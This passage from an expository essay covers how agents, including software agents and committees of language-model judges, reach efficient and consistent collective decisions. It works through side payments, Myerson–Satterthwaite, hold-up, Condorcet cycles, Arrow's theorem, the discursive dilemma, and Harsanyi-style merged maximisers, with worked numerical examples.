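A prisoner's dilemma has this weakness only when the temptation to defect is large enough. With the two prisoners' payoffs, A would have to pay B just over 1 to cooperate while A defects, leaving A with just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. In that game, separate promises can sustain cooperation, for instance if each agent promises to pay the other 1.5 if it defects while the other cooperates.

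Jackson and Wilkie also show that side payments can make outcomes worse. Some games have an efficient equilibrium when nobody can promise payments, but only inefficient ones when everybody can. This happens because each agent uses its promises to steer the other's behaviour to its own advantage. It does not depend on hidden information, costly bargaining or weak enforcement.

Requiring both agents to sign a single contract solves the problem. If A makes the only offer, it will propose that both contribute, because that gives it more to claim. The outcome is efficient, although A can again keep almost the entire gain. The order of moves also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that certain efficient outcomes survive more often when two players take turns making binding offers than when they make them at the same time.

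Mismatched promises are the easiest obstacle to efficient agreements for software agents to remove. A program can make its promise void unless the other agent's promise matches it, and can check that they match before either agent acts. People get the same protection by signing a single document.

### When each side hides what a deal is worth

Suppose a seller's cost for an item is 0 or 4, and its value to a buyer is 1 or 5. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own number. They should trade unless the cost is 4 and the value is 1.

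| | Value 1 | Value 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 0 | gain of 1 | gain of 5 |
| Cost 4 | no trade | gain of 1 |

The average gain from trade is (1 + 5 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.75, which is not enough to make both sides honest.

A buyer who values the item at 5 can pretend to value it at only 1. The buyer then gets the item half the time, when the seller's cost is 0, and pays at most 1 for it. This gains the buyer at least 4 half the time, or 2 on average, so a procedure that makes this buyer honest has to provide a gain of at least 2. Similarly, a seller with a cost of 0 can pretend that its cost is 4 and sell half the time for at least 4, so it also needs at least 2 to be honest. The buyer's value is high half the time and the seller's cost is low half the time, so keeping both honest requires an average total gain of at least 1 + 1 = 2, but trade produces an average of only 1.75.

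Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no negotiating procedure can ensure that every beneficial trade takes place if participation is voluntary and no outsider adds money. Their result applies when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. This shortfall arises because a buyer can always act as a buyer with a lower value would.

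When the seller has only two possible costs and the buyer only two possible values, the result depends on those numbers. If the cost were 0 or 3 and the value 1 or 4, the average gain from trade would be 1.5, exactly the amount needed to make honesty worthwhile for both sides. The loss can also be small. In the original example, a fixed price of 1 gives nobody a reason to lie. The only worthwhile trade lost is between a seller with a cost of 4 and a buyer with a value of 5, so the average gain is 1.5 out of a possible 1.75.

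Krier recognises that people may misstate what they want. He suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer pool their agents in a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single offer. Krier argues that exaggerating doesn't benefit an owner, because all the owners receive the same price and a high figure might prevent the deal.

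However, if every owner has to agree, the highest figure sets the common price. Suppose one owner would accept 10, another would accept 20, and the developer would pay up to 100 in total. If both owners are honest, each gets 20. If the second owner claims 45, each gets 45 and the deal still goes through. If the developer would pay only 80, the same claim raises the total to 90 and prevents a good deal. Krier also proposes taxing owners on the price they claim. The tax makes exaggeration costly, but honesty is an owner's best strategy only if the rate is right.

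Hidden information remains an obstacle even with better agents, because an agent that serves its owner well will hide information when doing so benefits the owner. Shahidi and colleagues expect shoppers' agents to withhold some information to get lower prices. Letting other agents inspect an agent's instructions would not solve the problem, because an owner who values an item at 5 can tell their agent to pay no more than 1, and the other agents would see only the limit of 1.

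Agents can reduce the loss by searching more widely. In a market with many buyers and sellers, each trader has less influence on the price and so gains less by pretending. This doesn't help the homeowners, because the developer needs their particular land.

### When the contract doesn't cover what happens

Contracts are incomplete when they don't specify what the parties should do in every situation. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or may be unable to describe it precisely enough for anyone to enforce the terms.

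Suppose a supplier could spend 6 on a machine that makes a part worth 10 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. The buyer's design will keep changing, so the two can't describe the part in advance. Once the supplier has paid for the machine, they bargain over the full 10. If they split it equally, the supplier gets 5 after spending 6. The supplier foresees this and doesn't buy the machine, so the two miss out on a joint gain of 4. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

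The buyer would promise in advance to pay 7, but without a description of the part, nobody can later establish whether the supplier delivered the right one. The buyer could instead pay for the machine, which works if the investment is something it can buy and inspect. This works less well if the supplier has to put effort into learning the buyer's business.

The parties could also try to prevent later bargaining with a harsh clause, such as one that requires the supplier to destroy the part unless the buyer pays 8. If the buyer then offers only 5, both would do better to sign a new agreement cancelling the clause than to destroy a part worth 10, and nothing prevents them from doing so. The buyer knows this from the start, so the clause doesn't deter it from making the low offer. The ability to make binding agreements later therefore weakens the ones that agents make now.

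Software could make the clause irrevocable, but then the parties could not adapt when circumstances change. Suppose they can describe the part after all and fix a price of 8, but the cost of making it then jumps from 6 to 20. They should cancel the order, because the part is worth only 10 to the buyer. Cancelling would lose the buyer 2 and spare the supplier a loss of 12, so any payment between 2 and 12 from supplier to buyer would leave both better off. An unchangeable program would force the supplier to deliver anyway, wasting 10. The towns' promise never to form a pair has the same drawback. It deters a town from leaving only if the other two cannot undo it, even though undoing it would give those two more in total.

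Software agents can still make contracts more complete. They can draft terms for many more situations than a lawyer has time for, and they can use sensors or logs to verify some events that a court could not. They don't necessarily do this by default, as the catering contracts showed.

Delegating to an agent also creates a second incomplete agreement, between the agent and its owner. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an owner cannot specify every case the agent might meet. Owners may be unable to state their preferences fully, and agents may misinterpret what their owners do say. A contract between two agents can therefore be precise and perfectly enforced, yet commit both owners to something neither wanted.

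## Can a group that votes decide as consistently as one agent?

Even if every agent keeps every agreement, a group still has to decide what to agree on, and many groups decide by majority vote. A sensible agent that prefers plan X to plan Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, but a group of such agents voting this way may not, even when each vote is honest and everyone respects the result.

### Three plans that beat one another

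Suppose the three delivery firms have merged and must choose one of three sites for a shared depot. The table shows what each site is worth to each firm.

| Firm | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A and C prefer X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. Every site therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

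If the firms vote on two sites and then put the winner against the remaining one, whoever sets the order decides the result, because the site left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it is between Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X. If it is between X and Z, Z wins and then loses to Y.

An agenda-setter can also charge for each vote. Suppose the firms have chosen X, and a consultant offers to switch them to Z for a fee of 0.3 from each firm. B and C each gain 1 from the switch, so they accept. The consultant then offers Y for the same fee, which A and B accept, and finally X, which A and C accept. The firms are back at X, and each has paid 0.9. A majority gained from every switch, but all three firms are now worse off, so an inconsistent group can also end up with an inefficient outcome.

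The firms lose less money if they can look ahead. Suppose they know that the consultant will make at most these three offers and will stop if they refuse one. B and C can then see that accepting Y leads back to X. Both prefer Z to X, so they refuse Y, and the firms pay only one fee. But whichever site the firms choose, a majority still prefers another.

Such cycles are more likely when there are many options. With three agents and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to show that if agents rank options at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. By its formula, three agents have at least a 43% chance of a cycle somewhere among 30 options, and at least an 84% chance among 100. But real preferences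 are not random, and cycles in actual elections are rare.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and others looked for better voting methods one at a time. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that a good method should meet and asked which methods meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any rankings the agents might have.
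- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences the group always adopts.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.

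Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options.

A common proof relies on Condorcet's cycle. A set of agents is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all the agents in the set do. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Any decisive set with at least two members can be split into two parts, P and Q. Suppose P's members rank the options X, Y, Z, Q's members rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone else ranks them Z, X, Y.

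P and Q both prefer Y to Z, so the group must too. To avoid a cycle, the group must rank X above Z or Y above X. But only P prefers X to Z, and only Q prefers Y to X, so either P or Q gets its way against everyone else. By independence, that set always gets its way on the pair, whatever anyone thinks of the third option. A further step extends this to every pair, so P or Q is decisive on its own. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive set to one agent, who is a dictator.

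### What each escape gives up

A group can escape the theorem by dropping any one of the conditions.

| Condition dropped | A method that then works | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority vote on options that lie along a line | A guarantee for other kinds of preferences |
| Social ordering | One option ranks above another only if all members of a fixed panel prefer it | Decisiveness, because each panel member has a veto |
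| Weak Pareto | A fixed ranking that ignores the agents | Any response to what the agents want |
| Non-dictatorship | Copying one agent's ranking | Any say for the others when that agent has a strict preference |
| Independence | Points for each position in an agent's ranking | Protection from the influence of a third option |

Restricting the domain is least of a drawback when the voters' preferences already satisfy the restriction. Suppose the firms are choosing the size of the depot instead of its site. Each has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. If the favourites are 10, 20 and 30 vans, the firms choose 20.

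This can't work for the three sites, because each is some firm's last choice, and when three options lie along a line in this way, nobody ranks the middle one last. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to a common line. Even that may not help if the options differ in both site and size. In the 1970s, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed that when options vary in several respects, majority voting usually leaves no option unbeaten, and a suitable series of votes can lead from any option to any other.

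Dropping independence allows the Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third when there are three options. The three sites then tie with 3 points each. Now suppose A changes its ranking to Y, X, Z, B changes to Z, X, Y, and C changes to Y, Z, X. Every firm still ranks X and Z in the same order, but Z now beats X by 3 points to 2 because the firms moved Y. Voters can exploit this by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last, even if they don't think it is the worst option.

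Social ordering, the condition that a group ranks its options consistently, matters most for comparing a group with a single agent. James Buchanan objected to it in 1954 because he saw no reason why a group, which has no mind, should have the consistent preferences of a person. Arrow later answered that a consistent ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path it takes. The example of the consultant's fees supports Arrow, at least for groups that vote repeatedly, but a group that votes once and disbands has less reason to care about consistency.

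Arrow's theorem also assumes that agents report only rankings, not how strongly they prefer one option to another. Methods that add up measured utilities, as in a theorem by John Harsanyi, use this information, but they require comparing one agent's utility with another's.

### Dividing a prize by majority

Coalitions can cycle in the same way. Suppose three agents divide a prize of 1, and any two can impose a division. *split a dollar game*, a LessWrong post, starts with equal thirds, which two agents can overturn by taking half each.

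No other division is safe either. In any division, at least one agent gets something, so the other two can take that share and split it between themselves. That is why the core of this game is empty.

Consider these three divisions:

| Division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Z | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

B and C prefer Y to X, A and C prefer Z to Y, and A and B prefer X to Z. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which a different majority coalition supports each change.

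### What a binding agreement settles

A binding agreement can stop the cycle. Suppose A and B take half of the prize each and sign a contract not to accept other offers. C can still offer A 0.6 of the prize, but A can't profitably take it. This works only if neither A nor B can cancel the contract alone. If all three agents sign, but any two can replace the contract by majority vote, the cycle can continue. If replacing it takes unanimous consent, any division of the whole prize will stand, because any change would leave someone with less.

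The first agreement the agents reach is therefore the one that lasts. *The Condorcet paradox revisited* models this with three players who bargain over three options. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes an option or passes. If one other player votes for the proposal, it is accepted and the bargaining ends.

Suppose the firms choose their depot in this way, and each is equally likely to propose. After each rejection, there is a 10% chance that the talks collapse and everyone gets 0. If each firm always proposes its favourite site and at least one other accepts it, a new round is worth (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 to each firm on average, so a firm that rejects a proposal can expect 0.9 after allowing for the risk of collapse. When A proposes X, C accepts because it gets 1 rather than 0.9, so X wins. Similarly, Y wins if B proposes first and Z wins if C does.

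The firms then have a decision they can carry out, and no consultant can charge them for switching from site to site and back again. But this doesn't mean they prefer X as a group. B and C would still vote for Z if they could, and a different draw would have made another site binding. A single agent with consistent preferences would choose the same site whichever one was mentioned first.

### Two premises and a conclusion

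Groups also need consistent beliefs. Suppose the firms agree that they can deliver a parcel today if and only if the road is open and the van works, but disagree about the facts.

| Firm | Is the road open? | Does the van work? | Can we deliver today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each firm's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. A binding agreement makes it worse. If the firms have promised both to act on every majority decision and to deliver whenever the road is open and the van works, they can't keep both promises.

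A group can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains, the two procedures can give opposite results. Voting on the premises can give yes when voting on the conclusion gives no, and the reverse can also happen. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Philip Pettit describes three judges who must grant a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it, so voting on the conclusion grants the retrial and voting on the premises denies it.

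Which procedure is more accurate depends on whether both premises are true. Suppose each firm is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently of everything else. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion about 61% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so about 49% of the time. If at least one premise is false, and the three ways this can happen are equally likely, the rates are about 87% for voting on the premises and 92% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises is therefore better if missing a possible delivery is the worse mistake.

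The firms could also vote on one question at a time and let earlier decisions bind later ones. If they vote on the road and then the van, they have to conclude that they can deliver. If they vote on the road and then the delivery, they have to conclude that the van is broken, although two of the three think it works. The result is consistent but depends on the order of the questions, as it did with the depot sites.

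In 2002, Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When a group judges two propositions and whether both are true, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent individual judgments, give complete and consistent group judgments, treat all members equally, and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' judgments on that proposition.

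*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that a panel of experts can also violate a constraint they all accept when it takes the median or average of their numerical estimates. Suppose three experts forecast the number of customers, the parcels per customer and the total number of parcels. One expects 10 customers with 3 parcels each, for a total of 30, another expects 20 with 2 each, for a total of 40, and the last expects 30 with 1 each, for a total of 30. The median and average are both 20 customers and 2 parcels each, which implies a total of 40, but the median total is 30 and the average total is about 33.

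### Does a consistent group have a mind of its own?

List and Pettit use the discursive dilemma to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. An agent has to form judgements that are consistent enough to act on. A group can't guarantee this if it adopts the majority view of each proposition, so to be consistent it must sometimes overrule most of its members on some proposition. It may even reach a conclusion that no member accepts. Suppose delivery also requires a driver, and each of the three firms doubts a different one of the three conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so voting on the premises gives yes, although all three firms would answer no.

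List and Pettit take this to mean that we can't work out what such a group thinks about a proposition just from what its members think about it. They accept that the members' attitudes, taken together across all the propositions, determine the group's attitudes. But they hold that it makes sense to treat the group as an agent if it maintains consistent judgements and acts on them.

Critics reply that members can manipulate the procedure. If the firms vote on the premises, B's honest votes lead to a delivery that B thinks is impossible. B can prevent this by falsely voting that the road is closed, because the premise that the road is open then fails by two votes to one. We can't understand the group's new "belief" about the road without considering B's strategy, so the members' choices seem to explain the outcome better than a group mind does.

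This reply is strongest when members care more about the conclusion than about reporting their beliefs honestly. List and Pettit's account could still apply to groups whose members vote sincerely, so the reply doesn't show that groups can never be agents. But overruling the majority is not enough to make a group an agent. A spreadsheet that derives the conclusion from the votes on the premises can also overrule the majority, and few people would call it an agent. The firms would come closer to being a group agent if they kept acting on the derived conclusion even when most of them disagreed with it. A binding agreement could help by committing them to a procedure in advance, though it couldn't make their votes sincere.

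### Committees of language models

Researchers often have several language models vote on an answer, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. Condorcet gave the classic argument for this. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

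*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three benchmarks, with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one benchmark, the committee was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 84.2% and beat the committee. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so the nine were worth only about two independent votes.

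The study measured accuracy rather than consistency, and shared mistakes affect the two differently. Condorcet cycles and discursive dilemmas arise only when members disagree in particular ways. If all nine models made exactly the same mistakes, their majority would be as consistent as any one of them, but no more accurate. Adding models that make different mistakes could therefore improve accuracy while making inconsistent group answers more likely.

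Other studies have looked for cycles in the answers of a single model. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o-mini, compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but the cycles were concentrated in certain documents.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is closer to a study of voting. GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models' answers to many prompts, and the researchers averaged its verdicts for each pair of models, which is much like counting each prompt as a vote. Cycles between models were rare after averaging. But the researchers also ranked the models by their results against a single baseline model, using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. Whoever picks the baseline can therefore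 influence the ranking, as the agenda-setter could with the depot sites.

How researchers combine a model's judgements also affects their consistency. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles from averaging all the verdicts a model might give, weighted by their probability, than from taking only the most likely one. The average reflects how strongly the model leans each way, a kind of information that Arrow's framework leaves out.

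A single model may resemble a committee internally. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model contains several consistent rankings of the options, each reflecting different values, and that its answers come from a weighted combination of them. The paper calls this a "parliament of thoughts". Each ranking would be free of cycles, but combining them could still produce cycles, as it did with the three firms' votes. If this is right, replacing a committee with one model might not make decisions consistent.

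## Can agents with different goals merge into one maximiser?

The three firms' votes on a depot formed a cycle partly because a vote doesn't measure how much each firm gains or loses. The firms could instead let a single agent, whose goal combines theirs, choose the site. Suppose this agent counts A's payoff double and the others' once. Site X is worth 2 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C, so it scores 2 × 2 + 0 + 1 = 5. Y scores 4 and Z scores 3. Scores can't form a cycle, so the agent chooses X whatever order it considers the sites in.

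The standard model of such an agent is the expected-utility maximiser. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and a probability to every possible state of the world. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves this way if its preferences meet four axioms. The first three are that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences contain no cycles, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. The fourth, independence, is that replacing a prize in a lottery with one the agent likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse for the agent.

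### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a merged agent of this kind has little freedom in choosing its goal. His theorem has three premises:

- Every member maximises expected utility.
- The group also maximises expected utility.
- If every member likes one option at least as much as another, so does the group. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

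The members and the group also agree on the probabilities. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant,

with no negative weights.

To see why, suppose two options give every member the same expected utility. Every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on its members' utilities. If a fair coin decides between two options, each member's expected utility is the average of its utilities for the two, and the group's is likewise the average of its own two. The rule that turns the members' utilities into the group's must therefore preserve averages, including the weighted averages that biased coins produce, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. If an option helps one member and doesn't affect the others, under the Pareto principle the group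 can't rank it lower, so no weight needs to be negative.

### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each agent's utility gets. The unit of utility is arbitrary, because doubling all of A's utilities changes none of A's choices. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) describes a solution that Dhillon and Mertens derived in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their rule rescales each agent's utilities so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, then adds them up. By this rule, the three depot sites tie. But suppose somebody proposes a fourth site, W, worth −2 to A and 1 to each of the others. A's worst option is now much worse, so rescaling shrinks the differences between its other options. The totals become 1.5 for X, 1.75 for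 Y, 2 for Z and 1 for W. Z wins, although it was A's least favourite of the original three and nobody has changed their mind about those sites. Rescaling also gives an agent that barely cares about the result as much say as one whose survival depends on it.

Other critics object that a sum of utilities ignores fairness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites a 1967 paper by Peter Diamond as an example of the debate about distributional equity that followed Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two people have equal claims to an indivisible prize. A group that adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent between giving the prize to one of them and tossing a coin, but many people think the coin toss is better.

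### A cake that goes to one agent

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a related objection in 2025. Suppose A and B each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they form a maximiser that gives A's utility a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. If A receives a share a of one cake, the total is

wa + (1 − w)(1 − a).

The maximiser gives A the whole cake if w is above 1/2 and gives it all to B if w is below 1/2. If w is exactly 1/2, every division scores the same, so the slightest incentive could lead the maximiser to give the whole cake to either agent. No choice of weights makes it prefer an equal split.

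A and B could toss a coin to decide who gets the cake. That would be fair, but a maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of theirs. The loser would also have a strong reason to renege. Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that nothing in the merged agent protects A's interests separately from B's. A and B might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't include that.

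### Replies from the efficient frontier

One commenter replied that Ngo had not taken linear utility seriously. An agent that values cake in proportion to its amount should accept slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and none otherwise.

For example, suppose A and B have £2 each. A cake will cost one of them £1 and the other £2, but they don't yet know who will get the lower price, and each is equally likely to. Alone, each would buy either two cakes or one, for an average of 1.5. A merged agent that gave them equal weight would spend all £4 on cakes for whoever gets the lower price. Each would then have a 50% chance of getting four cakes, for an average of 2. Both do better on average by merging, even though one will end up with no cake.

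Most agents value each extra slice of cake less than the one before, so maximising a weighted sum of their utilities divides the cake between them. If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, equal weights split the cake in half. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A about 69%.

Another commenter made a more general argument. If two agents, A and B, merge, they should choose a Pareto-efficient merger, because otherwise they would be passing up a better one. Every efficient merger maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this geometrically. They treat each possible merger as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The agents can toss a coin between any two mergers, so the set of points has no dents. At any point on its efficient edge, a straight line can therefore touch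 the set without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives the weights for which that merger scores highest.

In Ngo's example, the edge is a straight line, so all points on it tie when the weights are equal, and the agents need a coin flip or another rule to choose one. Where the edge curves, the weights usually determine a single division.

Ngo accepted the points about linear utility and diminishing returns, but said that this kind of merger fails when the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. An agent that seems expensive to serve can demand a larger weight as compensation, so both agents have reason to exaggerate their costs. Once the prices are known, the agent with the expensive cake gets nothing from the merger. It could have bought a cake with its own £2, so it wants to leave. An ally of A could also offer the merged agent a discount on any cake that A eats, which would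 lead it to spend B's money on cake for A.

Another reply was that Ngo had confused outcomes with mechanisms. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach efficient outcomes without anyone reporting or adding up utilities. A weighted sum of utilities can therefore describe what a group achieves even if the group doesn't use one to decide.

The replies are correct if A and B agree about probabilities, know each other's utilities, can compare complete plans in advance, and can bind themselves to the one they choose. Ngo's objection holds if any of these conditions fails. A binding agreement solves the problem of a loser who wants to leave. Lying is harder to prevent, but the problem isn't specific to weighted sums, since no bargaining procedure can guarantee every beneficial trade when buyers and sellers hide what a deal is worth to them. Ngo's strongest point is that real agents can't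 foresee every situation, so weights that seemed reasonable when they negotiated may later produce a result that neither would have accepted. Harsanyi's theorem is still true, but this makes it a less useful guide to building a merged agent.

### A bet on the rain

A and B may also disagree about probabilities even if both are honest. Suppose A thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and B thinks it is 0.1. They have one cake to divide, and each values a share in proportion to its size.

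| Agreement | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A gets the cake if it rains, B if it doesn't | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both much prefer the bet. But consider a merged agent with a single belief, that rain has probability p, and a fixed weight w on A's utility. It gives the bet a score of

pw + (1 − p)(1 − w).

Giving A the cake whatever the weather scores w, and giving it to B whatever the weather scores 1 − w. The bet's score is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it can't be higher than both. For example, if p is 0.5 and w is 0.6, the bet scores 0.5 and always giving A the cake scores 0.6. The merged agent therefore never strictly prefers the bet to all the alternatives, whatever its belief and weights.

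Diminishing returns don't solve this problem. In Critch and Russell's version, a whole cake is worth 30 to either agent and half a cake is worth 20. One agent is 90% sure that the cake will be red, the other is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If they bet the whole cake on its colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A maximiser with fixed weights splits the cake if each agent has a weight between 1/3 and 2/3, which gives each of them only 20. Otherwise it gives the whole cake to one agent, so no choice of weights gives both agents 27.

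The bet is worthwhile only if the agents disagree enough. If each were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and they would do better to share.

### Influence follows accuracy

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what an efficient merged agent must do when its principals, the agents it acts for, have different beliefs. It must judge how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what has since happened.

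Suppose A and B start with equal weights. If it rains, A's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, so A has nine times B's influence and gets the cake. If it stays dry, B has nine times A's influence. Suppose also that they share a cake every day, and that each agent's probability of rain stays the same from day to day, whatever the earlier weather. After two rainy days, A has 81 times B's influence. After one rainy day and one dry day, they are equal again.

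The proof uses an imaginary coin. Suppose the coin decides, with probabilities equal to the initial weights, whether the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts, or works as B believes and only B's utility counts. The merged agent never sees how the coin landed. Its expected utility in this problem is the weighted sum that an efficient plan maximises. As the agent makes observations, it updates its probabilities for the coin by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. These probabilities are the shifting weights. The weights measure A's and B's influence, not the probability that either's values are correct. If A and B have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

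Critch was thinking of two countries that must decide whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. A shared system looks better to each country if each expects events to confirm its own beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), developed the same framework.

The theory assumes that A and B know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If A learns that B is just as well informed and thinks rain unlikely, A may have good reason to become less certain, and the two would then have less to bet on. Critch and Russell also note that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. After five more dry days than rainy ones, B would have 59,049 times A's influence. A would then get almost nothing from the arrangement and would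 leave if it could.

### Can a group combine its members' beliefs?

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, showed that no way of combining A's and B's beliefs will let them keep a single maximiser if the group must also obey the Pareto principle. As Brandl explains, the group's preferences must then be those of a single member, unless all the members share the same beliefs or the same utility function.

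Choices that affect only one member show why. A thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, so it would accept a bet that wins it one slice of cake if it rains and loses it eight slices if it doesn't, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. B doesn't care how much cake A has, so by the Pareto principle the group must approve. If the group gives A any weight, it must then think the chance of rain is at least 8/9. B would accept the opposite bet with its own cake, so if the group gives B any weight, it must think the chance of rain is at most 1/9. The group can't believe both, so it must give either A or B no weight.

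Less definite beliefs can sometimes help. Suppose A thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.9, and B thinks it is between 0.1 and 0.6. Each prefers one option to another only if it is better for every probability in their range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group with preferences of this kind can give weight to every member's preferences only if all the members' ranges share at least one probability. A and B's ranges overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, so the group could use that range.

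Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this solution is fragile. In his model, agents find some probabilities more plausible than others. The group can take every member's preferences into account only if some belief is most plausible to all of them. If A's single most plausible chance of rain is 0.50 and B's is 0.51, the group has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as its own.

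These results raise doubts about the Pareto principle. A and B both want to bet on the rain, but for incompatible reasons, since together they expect to eat 1.8 cakes when there is only one. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. It can lead them to choose something that both would reject if they agreed about the weather. Suppose that instead of the cake they could have a meal worth 0.8 to each of them. Both would still choose the bet, since each expects 0.9 from it. But if they shared any belief between 0.2 and 0.8 about the chance of rain, both would prefer the meal. Brandl gives a similar example and compares it to one by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, in which two gentlemen may both be willing to fight a duel because each expects to win.

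Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore applied the Pareto principle only to choices where the members agree on the probability of every outcome. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its belief is a weighted combination of their beliefs. Brandl adds conditions under which the group averages its members' beliefs and adds up their rescaled utilities. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Kurata and Nakamura similarly trace an impossibility result for imprecise beliefs to spurious unanimity, and avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto principle.

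In the rain example, the average belief is 0.5. With equal weights, the bet and every division of the cake then score 0.5, so the group has no reason to make the bet, even though both members want it. An agent that follows Critch's rule would make the bet, but its priorities would then depend on whether it rained.

The choice between these approaches depends on whether a group should respect a unanimous wish that rests on contradictory beliefs. Letting A and B bet over the cake is reasonable, because they know they disagree and nobody else bears the loss. The case for betting is weaker when the loser can't recover. For example, two countries might both agree to bet their influence over a shared AI system, and one could then lose nearly all control because of a single confident mistake.

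### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo proposes that agents bargain over how to make decisions, rather than over a common goal or a plan for every possible situation. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each agent does best by following it honestly.

His example is the rule "I cut, you choose". If A cuts the cake into two pieces that it values equally, it gets what it considers half, whichever piece B takes. B chooses first, so it gets what it considers at least half. Neither agent has to report a utility function or trust the other.

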